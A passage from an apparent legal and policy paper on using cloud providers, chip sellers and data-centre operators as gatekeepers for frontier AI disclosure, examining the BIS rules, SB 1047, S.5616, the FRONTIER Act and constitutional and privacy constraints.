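| Who has the duty | US companies that rent out computing and, through them, their foreign resellers | Operators of very large computing clusters | Cloud providers, sellers of export-controlled chips, owners of very large data centres |
| Trigger | A foreign person opens an account, or trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks | Any customer uses enough computing to train a covered model | A deal with a foreign person; for owners, having such a data centre |
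| Information | Identity, owners, payment, contact details, login addresses; the existence of the training run | Identity, payment, contact details, purpose, login addresses; whether the customer means to train a covered model | Name, owners, internet address, place of use; for data centres, location and owner |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | California's attorney general, on request | A new office in the Commerce Department |
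| Sanction | Civil or criminal penalties under emergency powers law | Up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones | Up to $1 million a day |

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

BIS was carrying out two executive orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, a general order on AI issued in October 2023, added that cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

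Both orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law under which a president who has declared an emergency can restrict dealings with foreigners and demand reports about them. Barack Obama had declared the relevant emergency in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Because of this legal basis, BIS could propose rules covering only foreign customers and had to justify its interest in AI training by the risk of hacking. The proposal did not consider whether a developer had published a safety framework.

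Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logged in from. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had "substantial control" over it. The provider would then have had to verify the identity of the customer and of any foreign owners or controllers, using documents or another method of its choice. Its written procedures would have had to cover refusing an account, monitoring it more closely or closing it when verification failed. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer last used the account.

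Identifying owners matters for an absent developer because a foreign group can quickly register a company in Delaware, and that company counts as American. BIS would have made the cloud provider identify the company's foreign owners. But its 25% ownership threshold is much looser than New York's, where a privately held developer must name everyone with a 5% stake.

A report on a training run would have needed only the customer's identifying details and the fact that the run existed, though BIS asked the public whether to require more. BIS left the size threshold to the Secretary of Commerce, who would set technical conditions later and revise them as the technology changed. Until then, Order 14110 supplied a default of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. The definition could cover all sufficiently large models, according to the law firm Morrison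 Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. That breadth would have been useful for safety disclosure. Nearly every general-purpose frontier model can write code, so a rule about hacking would have covered most of the models that concern California and New York.

A provider would have had to report a large training run if it knew about it. BIS used the definition of knowledge from its export rules, which includes awareness that something is highly probable and lets officials infer that awareness if a provider wilfully avoids the facts. This largely solves the problem from the CompuServe and Prodigy cases, in which the company that monitored less was better off. Each provider would also have had to describe its tools for detecting large training runs, or state in writing that it had none.

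Some foreign customers buy American computing through a local reseller. Providers would have had to make their foreign resellers run the same identity checks and pass on reports of large training runs. They would also have had to stop supplying resellers that refused. If a provider knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This closely resembles Van Loo's enforcer-firm, and the provider has the leverage to play this role, since a reseller needs Amazon or Microsoft far more than either needs the reseller.

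The penalties came from IEEPA, which allows a civil fine of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. If the transaction was the $140 million rental needed for a 10^26 run on H100 chips, the maximum fine would be $280 million. A fine that large would make any provider take reporting seriously. It might also make providers overcautious, as Hamdani warned, although a report harms the customer much less than a refusal.

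### What the rule would have cost, and who objected

BIS estimated the annualised cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because nobody knew how many companies resell computing. The low figure is based on 25 affected providers and no American resellers. The high figure also includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in a census count, although BIS thought most do not resell cloud computing. BIS did not estimate the benefits in dollars.

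The AI reports themselves would have taken little work. BIS estimated about 20 minutes for each, and few foreign customers train models large enough to require one. It also estimated 20 minutes to check and record an ordinary customer's identity, but a big cloud company has a great many ordinary customers. A rule covering only large training runs could therefore have required much less work.

The objections recorded in the proposal predate its AI provisions. BIS published an advance notice about identity checks in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Many generally supported verifying customers, but some commenters thought the checks would be ineffective because capable hackers would evade them. Others expected the threat of account bans to drive foreign customers to cloud companies based abroad. Most foresaw a burden on providers and wanted the department to weigh it against the benefit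 to national security. Some worried about conflicts with European or Californian privacy law.

Under the BIS proposal, providers could design their own checks according to risk. A provider with an approved programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity rules, but not from the requirement to report AI training.

BIS's most important concession was to leave out foreign subsidiaries, after commenters argued that Order 13984 didn't cover them. An American cloud company's foreign branch would have had to report, but a separate company it owned in Dublin or Singapore would not. A developer could therefore have avoided the reporting by signing its contract with the subsidiary.

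The rule meets three of Kraakman's four conditions, for the same reasons as any reporting duty on compute providers, but it does badly on prevention. The department could restrict the accounts of foreigners with a record of cyberattacks, or of customers from a country where such attacks were common, but it had no such power over a customer whose only fault was an unreported model. The lost business that commenters predicted is also a prevention problem, because customers who buy elsewhere avoid the gatekeeper.

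### After the revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had issued a final rule. His own Order 13984 remained in place, so the identity checks could in principle have gone ahead, but the reports on AI training lost their legal basis.

The argument that the reporting requirements could stand without Order 14110 is weak. It rests on the list of authorities at the head of the BIS regulation, which includes IEEPA and Order 13984 but not Order 14110. However, IEEPA gives its powers to the president, who must delegate them to the Commerce Department, and Order 13984 delegates only the power over identity checks, records and account restrictions. A president who wanted the reports could restore the requirements by signing a new order, without Congress. In 2026 the government took up foreigners' remote access to advanced chips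 through export controls instead.

### The computing clusters in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is better known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. When a customer used enough computing to train such a model, the operator of the cluster had to:

1. record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
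2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
3. keep a log of the internet addresses and times at which the customer gained access;
4. keep records of its checks for seven years, and give them to the attorney general on request;
5. be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

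The California section applied to both American and foreign customers but did not cover small accounts, which would have made it cheaper than the BIS rule. Covering American customers would also have made it better suited to disclosure, because a developer in Texas, like one abroad, can ignore a request from California.

But SB 1047 did not require operators to report to the state automatically. The attorney general had to ask for the information, which meant he needed some idea that a run had taken place. The section also required operators to be able to shut down a run, but did not say when they should do so. In Kraakman's terms, the bill made sure that the gatekeeper could detect and prevent misconduct, but did not require it to do either on the state's behalf.

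The fine was small for this industry. Renting out those 29,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each brings in $58,000 an hour, so the operator's fine for a first violation would have been less than an hour's rent. Fines for repeated and related violations could have reached $10 million in total.

SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as machines with fast connections and a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. S.5616 used the same figure for data centres, and it had been in Order 14110 before that. The number looks precise, but how many chips it represents depends on how one counts. At the H100's ordinary 16-bit rating, it comes to

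10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

which is more than three times as many as a developer needs to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. Only a developer in a hurry would rent that many, since at 40% of its rated speed such a cluster would finish the run in 29 days. But Nvidia also advertises a figure four times higher, for 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. If "theoretical maximum" means that figure, about 25,000 chips are enough, and the 100-day run falls inside the definition. A drafter who wants to copy this definition should state the number format, or simply count chip-hours.

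Newsom mentioned the duty on suppliers of computing power in the opening lines of his veto message but did not criticise it. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, so it might miss dangerous small models while burdening harmless uses of large ones.

### Risky customers and a register of data centres

Romney's bill, S.5616, was the most ambitious of the three. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and developers would have had to send the office test results before releasing a model. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to people in the United States, wherever the developer was based. The office could have prohibited a release, and anyone who knowingly defied it would have faced up to ten years in prison, though that would do little to deter someone who never enters the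 United States.

Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips had a secondary role. The office would write know-your-customer standards for their dealings with foreigners, including a duty to report potential customers or transactions "that could pose national security risks". No clause specifically required them to report a training run. A provider would have had to decide whether a foreign company with 30,000 chips and no test results on file was a national security risk. SB 1047 and the BIS rule mostly relied on size, which a provider can check from its invoices. With fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to meet the standards, a cautious provider might have reported every large foreign customer, much as it would have under a size-based rule.

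The bill's best idea for disclosure was to require anyone who owned a data centre capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and the owner's name. The resulting register would have included developers that own their chips and so do not rent from a cloud provider. A regulator could have used it to ask each owner who was using the machines, or to take the kind of power readings that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. The bill set no territorial limit on the duty, but the United States could hardly have enforced it against an owner with all its property abroad.

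As a gatekeeper scheme, S.5616 had the same strengths and weakness as the BIS rule, but its test for detection was vaguer. The Senate never considered fixing this. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

### Later laws and the FRONTIER Act

The state laws that followed put duties on developers but not on their suppliers. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended public information about models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, adopted these recommendations. It dropped SB 1047's duty to monitor private computing clusters but kept its plan for CalCompute, a public cluster. New York's RAISE Act also puts its duties on developers. According to Singer and colleagues, Illinois' SB 315 comes from the same line of legislation.

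The 22 July draft of Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports into federal law. It would also require outside audits, and continuing assessment of the largest developers by a licensed verifier. None of its clauses names cloud companies or data-centre operators, but three would still matter to a compute provider.

The bill has a filing rule like New York's and would fine a large frontier developer $10,000 for each day it operates without a current disclosure statement. The Commerce Department would publish a list of developers that have filed. A cloud provider could check a new customer against this list in a minute, and one sentence added to the bill could require this check before the provider rents out a large cluster.

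The definition of a large frontier developer would also make the provider's job a little easier than SB 53 does. To qualify, a developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. The provider can't see the developer's revenue, but it can see part of the spending in its own invoices.

The bill's emergency powers might apply directly to cloud providers. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to stop training or using it. The order would also bind anyone who, "with actual notice of the order, acts in concert or participation" with the developer. This could plausibly include a cloud company that received a copy and kept renting out the chips. The company would risk penalties of up to $10 million a day, and its managers would risk prison if they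 acted wilfully.

This would be a strong form of gatekeeping, but it would do little against a developer that only fails to file, because the Secretary must first determine, at least preliminarily, that there is an imminent danger. The order also takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer, and the bill has no procedure for serving a company that has no American address and doesn't answer letters. In that case, it would make more sense for the order to take effect when the government serves it on the compute provider.

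### Whether a state could impose the duty on its own

A national cloud company could challenge a state law in several ways. The most familiar is under the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Constitution limits states' power to burden interstate trade even where Congress has not acted. For example, if California required Amazon to report a customer from Singapore using chips in Oregon, Amazon could argue that California was regulating business outside the state.

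The argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The justices rejected the idea that large effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid. They distinguished laws that directly regulate deals between outsiders with no connection to the state. In 2015 a federal appeals court had struck down part of another California law for that reason, because it required sellers who lived in California to pay artists a royalty on sales that took place elsewhere.

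A state therefore needs a local connection to what it regulates. It could cover clusters on its own territory, though a developer would then rent in another state. It could instead cover any provider whose machines serve a model to the state's residents, wherever the machines are. This approach resembles the pork law and suits inference better than training, because a model in training has no users yet. SB 1047's cluster section didn't require a local connection, though a court might well have read that requirement into it.

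Courts also ask whether the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefit. A duty to report on a few dozen customers would probably pass this test, but a duty to cut customers off would be more doubtful, particularly if New York and California had different lists of whom to cut off.

Another objection is that foreign policy belongs to the federal government. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court considered a California law much like a gatekeeper duty. It required insurers doing business in the state to disclose the policies that they and related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. The court struck the law down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments about such claims. A state law aimed at foreign AI developers would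 invite the same challenge whenever the federal government was negotiating about AI. A law covering all large customers, like SB 1047, would be safer, so a state has good reason not to copy the BIS rule, which IEEPA confined to foreign customers.

Congress could also expressly bar states from imposing reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in safety transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A company that only rents out chips isn't a developer under the bill, so a state could apparently still make it report its customers. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all train their own models, which makes them developers. The transparency clause covers any disclosure by a developer about the training of "an AI model" if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, and it does not require the model to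 be the developer's own. Microsoft could therefore argue that the bill bars states from making it report a customer's training run. The result would be absurd, because a state could require reports from small cloud providers but not from the three largest.

A state rule requiring suppliers to demand proof of filing would fare worse under the bill. The bill's auditing clause includes any requirement that a developer register as a condition of training a model, and denying chips to developers that haven't filed has that effect, whoever enforces it. The bill spares generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so a state could try requiring data centres to identify every large customer, whatever it computes, and then look for the AI companies in the records.

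In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on interstate commerce grounds among others. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but a state that imposes a new kind of duty on cloud companies should expect to be sued.

### Privacy and free speech

A federal privacy law may be a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving a government body records about a customer, unless an exception applies. Congress had early data-processing bureaus in mind, but the wording fits a company that rents out chips. A state law that made providers report the names of their large customers to the government would require what the federal act forbids, and federal law would prevail.

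A state could use the exceptions to draft around this. With a subpoena, it can obtain a customer's name and address, the times and type of service and the means of payment. This is nearly everything SB 1047 would have required an operator to record about a customer, so the attorney general could have used a subpoena instead of the request the bill provided for. A subpoena works only when the state already knows which customer to ask about. For automatic reports, the provider could get the customer's consent in advance. Heim and colleagues wanted terms of service to explain what providers collect. A state could go further and require an explicit consent clause in every contract for a large cluster, so that a customer that refused consent would not get the cluster.

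Commerce would have faced the same problem, since a regulation can't repeal an act of Congress. The department could have replied that IEEPA is also an act of Congress and allows the president to demand reports. No court has ruled on these arguments for AI training. An act like S.5616 could create a new exception, as Congress did when it required online services to report child sexual abuse images.

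The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, mostly affects the procedure for demanding records. Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep a guest register and show it to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court objected that a hotel could not get a neutral review before it was punished for refusing. A state that demands a cloud company's records has to give the company a chance to get such a review. The company's customers have a weaker claim. In the 1970s the court held that people generally cannot object when their bank hands over its records of their accounts. It has since protected the location history of mobile phones, but an invoice for chips looks much more like a bank record.

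Reporting requirements raise a free speech issue because they compel companies to make statements. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California blocked parts of two state laws on this ground. One made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other made websites assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A report that a named company rented 30,000 chips for three months contains no opinion, and courts usually allow the government to compel such factual statements. If the state instead asked the provider whether the customer's safety framework was adequate, the 2024 decisions would become a serious problem. A requirement to report only metering and billing data is easier to defend legally, and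 it also better fits Kraakman's condition that detection be affordable.

A foreign developer refused service under a state law would have little basis for a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. The developer's American users do have such rights, including a right to receive information from abroad. But in January 2025 the court upheld a federal law that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines if they kept serving TikTok under Chinese control, accepting the government's concern about American users' data. A state would have to show a comparably concrete danger, and a developer's failure to file a form might not be enough.

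## The 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

The US government eventually made companies check who rents large amounts of computing, but it did so through export controls and for a different purpose. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from certain countries from renting abroad the chips they may not buy. The listed countries are Macau and the 22 under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

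The rule makes gatekeepers of chip suppliers and data centre operators, because BIS has more power over them than over remote users. For example, if a company in Shanghai logs in to a data centre in Norway, BIS has little power over the Shanghai company. It has a lot of power over the American company that sold the chips, and some over the Norwegian operator, which will want to buy more.

### From the seller to the data centre

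Suppose that an American server maker receives an order from the Norwegian data centre. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a listed country. TPP, or total processing performance, is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. The checks then run as follows:

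1. The seller asks the data centre how it screens its customers, and keeps the answer so that it can show it to BIS. The screening has to cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
2. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the seller has a red flag, a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead. Until it does, BIS presumes that it knows of a forbidden use.
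3. If the seller knows of use above the threshold, it applies for a licence. BIS decides case by case, and the usual exceptions to export licensing are not available.
4. If the seller needs no licence, it ships the chips and tells the data centre that a later change to such use would require BIS's permission.
5. The data centre then has to watch its own customers. If it begins to provide more than the threshold to companies from listed countries, its owner or operator must get a licence.

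The second step matters most. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal blog post that quotes the relevant note, explains that an exporter must be able to produce information about its customer's customers to show that it lacked knowledge. BIS's 2024 proposal already treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but an official would have had to infer it from the facts. Under the new rule, missing information is enough to treat the exporter as having knowledge, so it gains nothing by not asking its customer.

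The fifth step gives BIS some control over chips that have already shipped. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new "transfer" of the chip within the foreign country, even though the chip stays where it is. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this makes a data-centre operator liable even if it had no part in importing the hardware, with no exception for American operators abroad.

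Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, according to BIS, a licence may also be necessary when a data centre's customer is from an unlisted country but trains or helps train models for a company from a listed one, or supplies it with models. If the Norwegian data centre rents chips to a Swiss company, it would have to find out what the Swiss company does for its own clients. Invoices and power meters can't show this, so the data centre would have to rely on contracts and on questioning the customer, who could lie.

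An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings either, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system. A digital link is enough for data centers to count as linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines for customers from listed countries separate from the rest. The firm also suggests that the industry comment on how BIS calculates the total.

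Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, a 90-day period, to get a licence. Those that operate without one after that "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which existing prohibition this licence would lift. The threat is still serious, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers to one that can. A dominant chip designer therefore has much the same power over most data centres as Van Loo's enforcer-firms do over their partners.

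The one use that BIS exempted from licensing is data-centre computing that only runs commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. Claiming the exemption requires filing a report with BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

The rule also tightens checks at the start of the supply chain. A foundry must generally presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show it. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over the most advanced AI chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers headquartered in Israel, which can't qualify as "authorized" and must rely on approval.

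### The threshold in chips and years

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The product is the same for 8-bit numbers, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in SB 1047's definition of a cluster.

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* lists equivalents for newer hardware, including 334 Nvidia B200 chips or five GB200 racks of 72 chips each. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $13 million a year.

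That is very little for training a frontier model. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP can perform

12,000,000 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

and at 40% of that speed, 3 × 10^17. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or just over a year. A run at California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both times.

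| | Aggregate TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| BIS threshold of November 2026 | 12 million | 758 |
| A run of 10^25 operations in 100 days | 46 million | 2,900 |
| A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days | 463 million | 29,000 |
| A "computing cluster" under SB 1047, at 16 bits | 1.6 billion | 101,000 |

BIS set the threshold this low partly because it is concerned about running models as well as training them. At 40% of their rated speed, the same 758 chips could process up to 150,000 tokens per second with a model of a trillion active parameters. Chips usually run less efficiently than that when generating text, but even a fraction of this rate would support a sizeable commercial service.

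The threshold measures the speed of the machines that companies from listed countries can use, not how long they use them or how large the data centre is. So a small data centre that rents five racks to a Chinese laboratory needs a licence, while a huge one with only a few such customers may not. For safety disclosure, this means that almost any run big enough to interest California would be far above BIS's threshold if the customer came from a listed country.

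### Licences for five countries

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users. BIS judges each application on its effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well the country's government cooperates on enforcement. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among certain preapproved companies are exempt.

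In the five countries, a recipient with an American headquarters or ultimate parent is exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The supplier must file each report by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the number of units and the date.

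Together with the licence applications, these reports will give BIS a fairly current picture of who is installing advanced chips in Southeast Asia. A safety regulator would also find this information useful, since a company can't secretly train a very large model in a data centre if someone has counted its chips. But the monthly reports cover American companies that California and New York can already regulate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also keeps much licensing information confidential, so BIS could not simply forward its files to a state agency.

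BIS is pressing governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Malaysia has begun to collect its own information, and its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

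### The gap left in 2023

BIS first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It revised those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision extended licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also required a licence to export advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese company could not have the chips delivered to its branch in Singapore. It was much less clear whether the company could rent somebody else's chips there. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how demand then rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

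In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control the worldwide distribution of chips with the AI Diffusion Rule. Sellers would have needed a licence for almost every country, with easier terms for 18 close allies. Without a licence, they could have sold any one buyer chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

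Data-centre companies could also have applied for approval in advance. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two forms. A "universal" authorisation would have let a company from the United States or an allied country build data centres in most of the world without further approval, provided it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. A "national" authorisation would have let companies from other countries outside the embargo build in specified places up to a specified size. Both would have come with reporting duties and limits on what the data centres could do.

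Unlike the 2026 rule, which asks each seller to investigate, this approach would have had BIS vet the data centre once and make its supply of chips depend on continued good conduct. Such an authorisation could easily have included a condition about customers' safety disclosures.

The AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the trained parameters of closed models that had taken at least 10^26 operations to train, as Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The rule exempted models with published parameters, so a developer could have avoided this control by publishing its model's parameters. California later chose the same 10^26 threshold for SB 53.

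The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS instead issued guidance that treated supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag, because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller could go ahead if it resolved that concern. BIS also advised sellers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. For comparison, 95 H100 servers draw less than one megawatt.

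The guidance left the status of ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies uncertain for eighteen months. The 2026 rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its data-centre authorisations and its control on trained parameters.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS had said for years that it didn't regulate rented computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud company sends its customer only the results of a calculation, not the goods, software or technology that export law covers.

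BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through the cloud, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale says that BIS apparently thought it needed a change in the law, and that it is unclear whether the agency has authority for every part of the rule.

The best argument for BIS is that the rule regulates chips, not services. BIS has always controlled what foreign buyers do with American goods, and its regulations define a transfer to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. A data centre that switches 1,000 chips from Norwegian customers to a Chinese laboratory has arguably changed their end use. The argument works well for new sales, where BIS plainly may ask what the buyer will do with the goods. It is weaker for chips that a data centre bought lawfully years ago, because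 the only new event is the service, which BIS used to say it didn't regulate.

In the rule's preamble, BIS also claims that much of this was already illegal. It says the 2023 control on exports "for an entity" always covered sales in which a company from a listed country was the data centre's only or main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

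The words "for an entity" can have that meaning. If a Singaporean company buys chips under an agreement to rent all of them to one Chinese customer, it is natural to say that it bought them for that customer. But when BIS issued the 2023 control, it asked the public how it should deal with rented computing, and Heim and Egan's comment was one of the replies. The May 2025 guidance also treated training for Chinese companies as a sign of possible trouble, but did not suggest that the arrangement was itself illegal whenever the Chinese customer used most of the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the ban had always existed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A court might well agree if BIS tried to punish a company for a deal from 2024.

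The question of who wrote the rule adds to the doubts about how settled this policy is. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

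Companies may have few chances to challenge the rule in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's work from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations, so a company could contest the rule only when defending itself against a penalty. Few data centre operators will want to do that, since BIS also decides whether they can buy more chips. BIS can therefore probably get wide compliance even where its legal position is doubtful.

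### How well chip sellers have checked their customers

Chip controls depended on sellers' checks well before 2026, and those checks often failed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough for nearly five clusters of 29,000 chips if the chips were as good as H100s and could be assembled in one place. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips.

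In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, mainly to China, using false paperwork about the goods and their recipients. Others in the same investigation, which the department named Operation Gatekeeper, allegedly relabelled chips with the name of an invented company.

In a larger case, in March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. The three allegedly sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing that many would go on to China, and set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. If the allegations are true, some of Supermicro's own people arranged for its compliance department to get false answers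 when it asked the right questions.

The Vanguard USA, citing a TechCrunch report, says that Huang resigned days before the 2026 rule amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The New York Times had reported in 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese companies get round the controls. Nvidia said at the time that its own inquiries had found no diversion.

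Nvidia decided to require location software at some foreign cloud companies only at the end of November 2026, after the rule was in force. This case meets Kraakman's condition that private incentives are weak. Nvidia earns money on each chip it sells, and it had the technical means to track its chips long before it required any customer to use tracking.

These cases involve hidden shipments, but remote access is partly a different problem, because many data centres served Chinese customers openly, thinking it was legal. A large operator with American lenders and a standing order for next year's chips will probably stop or apply for a licence, even if the seller does not investigate. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns those who own or finance data centres to review their customers too, so chip sellers will not be the only source of pressure.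 The rule should be much less effective against front companies, because step one depends on documents from the data centre, and smugglers have shown that they can produce them.

Honest sellers may also become too cautious. A small data centre in an unfamiliar country may not have the records to resolve a red flag, and a seller with more orders than chips loses nothing by selling to another buyer. This caution would most likely hurt small operators that have no Chinese customers.

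The rule meets three of Kraakman's conditions reasonably well where the buyer is honest. BIS can't easily punish a developer in China, sellers won't check enough on their own, and the companies with the chips can cut the developer off. Detection is doubtful because, although counting a customer's chips is cheap, finding out who ultimately owns the customer and whom it is working for can be slow and expensive. Prevention also depends on how far developers can do without American chips.

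### What a disclosure condition would require

The rule's licence requirement depends on who the customer is, so a Chinese developer that has tested its model thoroughly and published the results needs the same licence as one that has published nothing. A developer in Switzerland with no Chinese owners or clients could rent 30,000 chips in Norway, train a model using 10^26 operations and leave every letter from California unanswered. The seller could collect all the information BIS expects and find no red flag.

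The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. Chips that stay in the country have not been exported, so *BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing rented from an American facility. A Chinese company could in principle rent computing in Virginia that a provider in Norway would need a licence to offer. The abandoned 2024 proposal had roughly the opposite gap. A disclosure condition would need to cover data centres both in the United States and abroad, or developers would move to whichever it left out.

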